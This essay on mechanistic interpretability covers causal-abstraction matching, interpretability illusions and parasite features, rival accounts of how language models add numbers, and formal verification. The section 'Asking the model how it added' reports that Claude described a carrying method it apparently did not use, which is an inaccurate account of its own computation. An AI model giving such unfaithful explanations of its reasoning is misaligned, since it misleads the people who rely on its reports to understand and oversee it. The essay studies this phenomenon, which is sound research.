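Even with a suitable restriction on the map, more than one algorithm may match. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva conclude that a match is necessary but not sufficient for saying that a network runs an algorithm.

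Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the equality task, another algorithm works out only whether the first two lists are equal, then computes the final answer in one step. A network that computes both equalities would also match this algorithm, because the algorithm describes the same process in less detail.

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the algorithms that match the network give different answers on inputs the designers care about. If ears and lamplight always occur together in the photographs, researchers can't use swaps or causal scrubbing to distinguish an algorithm that detects ears from one that measures lamplight.

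Sun and Toneva test whether two networks run the same algorithm without having to name it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants should still run the same algorithm. Then they check whether the second network's activations are as similar to those of the first network's variants as the first network's own activations are. A score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

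One test of the method used networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks built for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia.

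In principle, designers could build a reference network that runs the intended algorithm and compare a trained network with it. That may work for sorting or arithmetic, but nobody knows how to write down an algorithm for recognising cats. The method also requires correctly identifying the parts of each network that don't matter.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that swapping activations along a single direction can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe these "interpretability illusions" as combining a direction that reflects the feature but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that would affect the output but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs.

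Suppose a layer has three activations, *a*, *b* and *c*. On ordinary inputs, *a* and *c* are both 1 if a feature is present and −1 if it is absent, while *b* is always 0. The later layers ignore *a*, compute *c* + 3*b*, and output "yes" if the result is positive, so on ordinary inputs the output depends only on *c*.

Suppose the base has the feature, with (*a*, *b*, *c*) = (1, 0, 1), and the source lacks it, with (*a*, *b*, *c*) = (−1, 0, −1). Swapping the value along the direction halfway between *a* and *b* reduces both *a* and *b* by 1, so the base's activations become (0, −1, 1). The network then computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs "no". The reverse swap changes "no" to "yes". Both swaps use a difference in *a* to change *b*, which the network never does by itself. A researcher who saw only the changed outputs could wrongly conclude that the network stores the feature along this direction.

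Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be valid even if part of it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. An earlier layer may store a variable in a direction that only partly overlaps with what later layers read. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1 when the feature is present and both −1 when it is absent, and that later layers read only *b*. The network then stores the feature in the direction halfway between *a* and *b*. A swap along that direction changes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), just as replacing the input with one that lacks the feature would.

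Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored component does not by itself discredit an intervention. The two cases in this example differ in whether *b* varies with the feature before the intervention, which researchers can measure on ordinary inputs. The dispute therefore doesn't have to remain about definitions.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the problem doesn't require a dormant direction. Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". They add a unit that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A search can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction would then change "is" to "are", as if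 the model computed the verb's number from the subject's gender.

They call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that steers the output, although the network doesn't connect the two when it runs normally. The network may regularly use both directions for other purposes. Real models don't need the extra unit, because they hold plenty of information that a given task doesn't require, as the tests with probes showed.

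Linear maps make such links especially easy. For a single swapped entry, the activations after the intervention are

*h*(*b*) + [*r* · (*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*))] *w*

where *r* is the direction along which the map reads the difference between source and base, and *w* is the direction in which it writes the change. A general linear map can choose *r* and *w* almost independently. If the inputs differ by 2 along the gender direction, and *w* contains five times as much of the verb direction as of the gender direction, then the swap moves the activations by 10 along the verb direction. Inputs of the same gender hardly differ along *r*, so swaps between them leave the verb alone, just as the false algorithm requires.

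A rotation requires *r* and *w* to be the same direction. If the verb direction doesn't vary with gender, the swap can move the activations along the verb direction by at most half of their difference along the gender direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a rotation can still produce a perfect false match, but the inputs have to differ along one direction by much more than the swap needs to move the activations along the other.

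The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models. They used a rotation followed by a linear stretch within a single plane, which allows only slightly more freedom than a rotation alone. On the gender task, this map made GPT-2 medium and Qwen2, a Chinese language model, favour the verb that the false algorithm predicted. A rotation alone worked about equally well in GPT-2 medium, shifting the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 13 at the best layer, but it worked less well in Qwen2.

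This parasite would not fool anyone, because nobody would propose that gender determines the number of an English verb. The carry is more troubling, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had included it as a plausible variable. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it. With the freer map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could swap the carry and usually get the answer the algorithm predicted.

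To check whether the model used this direction, they trained the same kind of map to match absurd algorithms. In one, losing the carry lowers the answer by 3 instead of 10, so 27 + 64 becomes 88. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. The match for 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model carries, since nearly any amount would have matched.

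They also moved the activations to different points in the plane that the search had found and recorded how the answer changed. The activations for sums with a carry differed from those for sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. To raise or lower the answer by 10, the researchers had to move the activations along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first.

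For comparison, they repeated this analysis for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a feature that language models do use. Ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. The network had therefore made the distinction in the direction that controlled the output, independently of the map.

Llama 3.1 might still compute a carry and store it in a nonlinear form or in another place. Researchers have proposed different accounts of how language models add, so a successful swap isn't enough evidence that the model uses the carrying algorithm.

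### Checks on a match

Researchers can guard against false matches by restricting the map, testing untrained networks, trying new inputs and removing the supposed variable. Each check catches different mistakes, and most have drawbacks.

The obvious response to the any-algorithm theorem is to restrict the map to a rotation, which can't contain a large lookup table. This makes a successful match more informative, although the results with GPT-2 medium show that rotations can still make false connections. A failed match becomes harder to interpret, because the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can separate, or the researcher may have picked the wrong variable. The latter happened when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in the Othello network, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

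*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers activations divided into blocks, with one concept for each block. It proves that changing the coordinates within a block preserves a match between the network and the algorithm, as long as researchers translate the interventions too. Mixing blocks can break the match. Suppose two concepts are stored as the bits *x*₁ and *x*₂, and someone replaces *x*₁ with a bit *y*₁ that is 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying *x*₂ into *y*₁, so the intervention no longer sets a single variable to a fixed value. Researchers therefore need to justify how they divide the activations into blocks, but not their choice of coordinates within each block. The theorem assumes that the blocks are right, so it can't show that a search has found the right ones.

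Testing an untrained network taklittle compute and exposes the worst cases. If a map can match the indirect-object algorithm to a network with random weights, the same score on a trained model is no evidence that the model uses that algorithm. But passing this check doesn't rule out parasite features. A network with random weights probably has no direction that reliably raises sums by 10, so a linear map would fail there. Training could create such a direction, and the map could then succeed by using it.

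An absurd algorithm is a better control for this purpose because it tests the map on the network that researchers want to explain. Hewitt and Liang used random labels in the same way to test probes. A match should count as evidence only if the proposed algorithm fits the network clearly better than false algorithms of similar complexity do. In the carry experiment, this control undermined the match more than anything else did.

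Testing a map on new inputs helps to show whether it has memorised its training pairs or found something systematic. In the indirect-object experiments, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their map failed when the test sentences used names not seen in training. Their untrained-network result therefore depends on a fairly weak test, which used new sentences containing names from the training set.

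Parasite features can pass much harder tests of generalisation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for their sentiment. They trained a map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative, whatever the adjectives were. The map still worked when both the nouns and the adjectives were new. On average, it made the predicted label 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Since the model distinguishes food from entertainment in general, a false link between this distinction and the sentiment generalises too. Testing a map on new inputs can therefore show that it has found real directions in the activations, but not that the network connects them.

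Ablation tests whether the network depends on what the search found. When the researchers removed the plane for the carry, Llama 3.1's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the carry plane may have mattered slightly. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce a carry, so if all digits are equally likely, a model that lost the carry information and always assumed a carry of 0 would get about 45% of the sums wrong.

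Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden a larger effect. A second copy of the carry would explain why removing the plane did almost no damage, but it would then be harder to explain why changing the value in that plane nearly always overrode the copy. The ablation, the absurd algorithms and the position of the ordinary inputs together make a parasite feature the most likely explanation.

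A large drop after an ablation would not have proved the opposite, because a parasite feature can include directions that the network needs for something else, and removing those would do damage. Ablation is also useless for a false algorithm like the one about gender and verbs, since the model doesn't perform that task.

For a claim like "this network carries", a reasonable minimum would be a match that meets three requirements. It should score higher than matches between absurd algorithms and the same network, and higher than matches on untrained control networks. It should also hold on new kinds of input. Finally, it should lie in a direction that already varies with the carry and affects the answer in ordinary runs. This last requirement addresses parasite features most directly, and it is the one that interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't measure.

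### Would single neurons be a safer choice?

The strictest alignment map assigns each variable to particular units, and researchers swap the activations of those units directly, without translating them first. Early work on causal abstraction did this, but many researchers switched to rotations because single units often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several studies challenged that view for units in the middle of a language model's feed-forward layers, which interpretability researchers call neurons.

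A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles in one open language model have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and says it depends on choices such as how much weight to give weak activations and what to count as a single job.

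In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can still do unrelated things on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

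Restricting swaps to neurons would rule out the mechanism that produces parasite features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer contributes. The network's weights therefore determine what activates a neuron and what it writes. A search can choose which neurons to swap, but it can't use a difference in one neuron's activation to change another's. Swapping the unconnected gender unit would have no effect, and swapping a neuron that controls the verb would leave its value unchanged unless it already responded to gender.

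This is a better argument for neurons than the 90% estimate. A neuron with two functions would still offer this protection, because any effect of the swap would go through a connection that exists in the network. That connection might be unimportant in ordinary runs, for example if other neurons normally cancel its effect, so researchers would still need the other checks.

Even if most neurons have one job, most of an algorithm's variables could be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An alignment map would have to assign such a variable to a group of neurons, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

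Large models may spread their calculations over more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that one model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested for each token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss for 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew about twentyfold. A restriction that is practical in a small model could therefore leave researchers with very large groups of neurons to search in a large one.

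The carry experiment also differs from these studies because Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their maps on the residual stream. Each entry of the residual stream is a sum of outputs from many neurons and attention heads, not a single neuron of the kind these studies examined. So the finding that neurons are easy to interpret is no reason to forbid rotations of the residual stream. To apply that finding, researchers would have to repeat the search inside the feed-forward layers, where they would miss any variable that attention heads compute and pass on without using neurons.

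Direct evidence on maps restricted to neurons is limited. In the equality task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried swapping individual units, selected one at a time, and this generally produced the worst matches. Their network had only 16 units in each layer, so the result may not apply to language models. More encouragingly, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few recurring directions. If neurons work equally well, researchers can avoid relying on the autoencoder's learned structure, which might not belong to the original network.

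The findings are a good reason to try neurons first, and to trust an algorithm more if it matches without a learned translation, but they don't justify rejecting an algorithm because no small group of neurons matches it. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are involved in several unrelated things, and that they can describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones. A variable that a network stores as weak activations across hundreds of neurons could be real and still fail the test.

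## How language models add numbers

It is easy to check whether a network adds correctly, because anyone can work out the right answer to a sum. Finding out how the network gets its answer has proved harder. The false match for the carry in Llama 3.1 showed that a search can seem to confirm that a model uses the method children learn at school when it probably does something else.

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama 3 models, which several of the main studies use, have a single token for every whole number up to at least 361. When one of these models answers 36 + 59 immediately, it has to produce "95" in one step, without first writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

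### A bag of partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied these two older models and two sizes of Llama 3 on the four basic operations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, and it stayed high when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of those layers.

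Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Some respond when the first number is even. In 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the scores of 158 and some wrong answers, and 158 gets the highest total. The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to types like these and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

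To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fitted the type's rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on problems that didn't fit it. Several other rules support each answer, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall further. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. The researchers had suspected instead that Llama makes mistakes where too few rules apply.

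Researchers listed the rule types after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the expected pattern was above 60%. The part that doesn't overlap could contain a more systematic method of adding.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number *a* are close to a weighted combination of *a* itself and the pairs

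cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the position of *a* on a circle that starts again after *T* steps. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. To add two numbers, a model could turn each circle by the angle for the first number and then by the angle for the second. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it implies |
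|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight line can then rule out 195. The small circles help distinguish neighbouring numbers. These are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, where a little noise could turn 95 into 94, but they are on opposite sides of the smallest circle.

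In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number with values from their formula, a helix. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

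They also traced the calculation through the network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

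The models do the adding in this step, so the evidence for how they represent numbers is stronger than the evidence for how they add them. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of Llama 3.1's behaviour than of the other models', and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation might be one of several methods.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using units that each tend to represent one concept, then calculated how much each active unit contributed to later ones. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) summarise the result in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, one path estimates that the sum is about 92, while another uses only the last digits to compute the final digit, 5. Combining the two gives 95.

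The estimate can be off by any amount less than 5 and the two paths will still determine the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate remained, and Claude answered 98. This is good evidence that the paths are at least partly separate. But the second network only approximates Claude, so the trace may leave out other parts of the calculation.

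The unit that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the publication year had to be 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude has therefore memorised something more general than a list of sums and their answers.

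### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours. The model represents the months on a circle with twelve positions, so it could have found February by moving halfway round the circle instead.

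The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where Llama represents the inputs and the result, separately for each task. In every task, Llama combined the inputs at layer 18. The researchers then swapped activations between tasks. Activations from 6 + 8 made Llama answer "February" to an unrelated question about months, and such swaps worked about as often as Llama answers questions about months correctly. In the other direction, activations from questions about months made Llama complete a sum with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. When Llama got a question about months wrong, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes seem to come from converting the sum to a month.

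Alignment searches can produce parasite features, but that is unlikely here for two reasons. First, the searches were not trained on swaps between tasks. Second, only 28 neurons in layer 18 write strongly to the directions found for addition, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle. Two of the neurons compute whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers, as one would expect if small circles separate close numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't investigate how the model turns 14 into February.

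### How far the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models don't use a single algorithm to add, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they do and name it. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

Much of the conflict comes from describing the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a partial rule, and its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a position on a circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons with a formula based on such periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Claude's two paths also fit this description, with the small circles giving the last digit and the large one giving the rough size. Arora and colleagues found single neurons in Llama 3.1 for the sum's last digit, its tens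 digit and whether it is even, so these features are not unique to Claude or to Anthropic's method.

Accounts still differ on whether a systematic operation combines the two numbers. A network could store its answers as positions on circles and still have memorised which pairs lead to which position. Some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9, don't fit a circular description. Feucht and colleagues found that for questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of their 28 neurons read the two inputs separately and multiply the results. The trigonometric identity requires products of this kind. But for ordinary sums, all the neurons mixed the two inputs before multiplying, so the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate remains unexplained.

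None of these accounts includes the carry used in schoolbook addition. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark that proposed the carry as a variable, warned that the apparent carry signal in Llama probably reflected the tens digit of the answer.

### Asking the model how it added

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace for this conversation showed the same features as the trace for the sum alone. Claude had described a correct method, but apparently not the one it had used.

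Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and nothing in that training requires the explanation to match its own calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after giving the answer, and need not draw on whatever produced the answer. More conversations with the model can't settle whether it did. If an explanation leaves out a known influence on the answer, the model may have drawn on that influence when explaining without mentioning it, or may not have drawn on it at all.

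Claude's reply is therefore good evidence that it knows the school method, but almost no evidence that it used it. People can also misreport their reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between faces and researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for a rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

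However, self-reports are sometimes informative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that other researchers had trained to make choices using random weights for different attributes. The weights these models reported correlated with the real ones at about 0.5, while reports from models without this training hardly correlated with them. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But the training may have taught the models a fact about their own preferences, which they then recalled. Even if it didn't, reporting a stable preference is different from reporting the steps of a single calculation.

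Steps that a model writes before its answer are better evidence, because the answer can depend on them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Probes could read the carry from the model's activations, but attempts to change it there mostly failed. In the fully trained version, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and direct patching never did. But blocking this version's attention to written steps about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random steps. So the written carries influenced the rest of the calculation, though other factors may also have helped determine the answer. A version from an earlier stage was similarly sensitive to the written carries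 without a comparable gain in accuracy.

### Whether partial rules amount to addition

A network that combined partial rules like Claude's and got all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right would compute the intended function if its designers cared only about those sums. No untested inputs would remain. This network is an idealisation, since GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98.0%.

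The model's last-digit rule also differs from a shortcut such as using lamplight to identify cats, which works only in some collections of photographs. The last digit of a sum always depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, however long they are, so no test could find a case where the rule and the correct answer disagree. The model can still get the sum wrong if its estimate isn't close enough.

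One view is that a network can add to the extent that it gives correct answers to sums it was not trained on, whatever its method. This standard rightly counts a computer chip as able to add, even though the chip works in binary and can only handle numbers up to a certain size. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) takes a demanding version of this view, on which a model that has truly learned to add 16-digit numbers should be able to add numbers with 100, 1,000 or even a million digits.

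The argument for judging a network by its procedure is that any test covers only some sums. Kripke's "quus" function matches addition up to a certain size but not beyond it, and a network could do the same just past the longest sums tested. Suppose one adder carries correctly but gets 1% of columns wrong, while another looks up its answers in a table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On two-digit numbers, the table scores 100% and the first adder about 98%. Someone who knew how both worked would still choose the first for three-digit numbers, without testing either on them.

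But judging by procedure can be too strict. Queloz and Beckmann describe a "heuristic exclusion fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a model has no sound method because it relies on a crude rule. Claude's estimate of 92 is wrong as an answer, but it is close enough to give the right answer when combined with the last digit. They think that a model can understand a task through several mechanisms that are reliable only together, but that any claim that it does must state the range of cases it covers.

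This seems the most useful position for verification. The network doesn't have to add by carrying, but a designer who says that it adds should say how large the numbers can be. The procedure it uses is evidence about where it will fail.

### Predictions for longer numbers

If a model applied each procedure unchanged to six-digit numbers, the results should look different:

| Procedure | Expected result |
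|---|---|
| A stored table of two-digit sums | No answer for any of them |
| Last digit and rough estimate | Last digit right, the others often wrong |
| Circles of up to 100 steps and a line | Last two digits right, the others only as good as the line |
| Carrying | All digits right, apart from slips |

For two-digit numbers, the estimate can be off by almost 5 in a sum of up to 198. For six-digit numbers, the error must still be less than 5, but the sum can be almost two million, so the estimate would have to be about 10,000 times as precise relative to the sum.

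Language models split long numbers into several tokens and usually write the sum from left to right. Before writing a digit, a model therefore has to predict whether the columns further right will produce a carry. Success on short sums doesn't guarantee that it has learned to do this. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a model trained to give answers directly was perfect on five-digit sums but showed little or no ability to add longer numbers.

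Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model, adds three ten-digit numbers. Its activations seem to represent the carry as a continuous quantity,

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in the model's estimate of 1.51 would do no harm. But if Φ were 1.98 and the model estimated 2.01, it would carry 2 and get the digit wrong by one. Qwen's errors did cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. Most of this evidence comes from reading the activations, so it doesn't establish that the model uses Φ to choose its digits.

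Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code and usually did so. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In the first, the model misaligned the digits of the two numbers before adding. In the second, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Sums of 9 and 10 are no harder than sums of 3 and 17 in the school method, but they would be harder for a model that estimates the carry imprecisely, because they are on either side of the threshold for carrying.

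GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each. Following the school method one digit at a time would not by itself produce this pattern.

For several models, the carrying mistakes looked roughly like independent random errors. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so with *p* = 1% a model would get about 82% of 100-digit sums right and practically no million-digit sums. The same would be true of a person who knew how to carry but slipped at that rate. A million-digit test therefore measures reliability as well as method, and failing it doesn't show that the method is wrong.

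A model might also change its method as the numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that two models' accuracy followed a simple curve as the length of the sums increased, while Gemini Pro's was erratic. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed algorithm, its accuracy followed the curve too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for different lengths. If so, even a complete account of how it adds two-digit numbers might not apply to twenty-digit ones.

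## Proofs about what a network computes

All the methods described so far test a network on only some inputs. A proof can cover every input, but only if someone first specifies the intended function mathematically. "The output is the sum of the two inputs modulo 113" is such a specification. Nobody has one for "the photograph contains a cat", because nobody can say exactly which combinations of pixel values show a cat.

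### What verifiers prove about photographs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the general problem in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on the input and a description of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output.

For image classifiers, researchers usually replace the missing specification with robustness, meaning stability under small changes. They try to prove that the network's answer for a correctly classified photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. The verifier calculates a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each class's score over all the altered pictures (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*). The proof succeeds if *l* for the right class is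 above *u* for every other class. Because such proofs take a lot of computation, Wang and colleagues concentrate on the most dangerous confusions. For a stop sign, ruling out "60 kph" matters more than ruling out "no passing".

Proving that a network is robust to small changes in its input is useful, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a cat detector actually detects lamplight, by measuring only how yellow a picture is on average. If no pixel's yellowness changes by more than ε, the average can't change by more than ε either. The detector's answer is therefore provably stable for every photograph whose average yellowness is more than ε from the detector's threshold.

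### Bounds, layer by layer

Even a small ε allows far too many altered pictures to try one by one, so verifiers calculate the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two units that replace negative values with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 1) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*)

The network's score is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the designers want to prove that it is positive whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. On this range, *h*₁ lies between 1 and 2, and *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. These bounds guarantee only that the score is at least 1 − 1 = 0, so they don't prove that it is positive.

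The score is in fact always 1, because (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. The calculation did not show this because it combined the lowest value of *h*₁, which occurs at *x* = 0, with the highest value of *h*₂, which occurs at *x* = 1. Splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 solves the problem. For *x* between 0 and 0.5, *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ is at most 0.5. For *x* between 0.5 and 1, *h*₁ is at least 1.5 and *h*₂ is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5 in both halves.

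Any property proved from bounds like these is true, but the bounds can be too loose to prove every property that holds. They tend to get looser with each layer. An exact answer is possible in principle for networks built from units like these two, but the number of pieces a verifier has to check can grow exponentially with the number of units. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers often use approximate bounds to save time.

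### Adding on a circle

Addition does have a specification, and researchers have worked out how a small network combines the two numbers, a step they could not isolate in language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than a full turn, so the answer is 37.

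This network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running it on all of them proves which function it computes. That leaves the question of how it does so. Nanda and colleagues found that it first turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them with the identities

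cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. Adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine, so the network doesn't have to subtract 113.

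With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others.

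Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence for this account:

- The network's representations of the numbers contain significant amounts of only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them.
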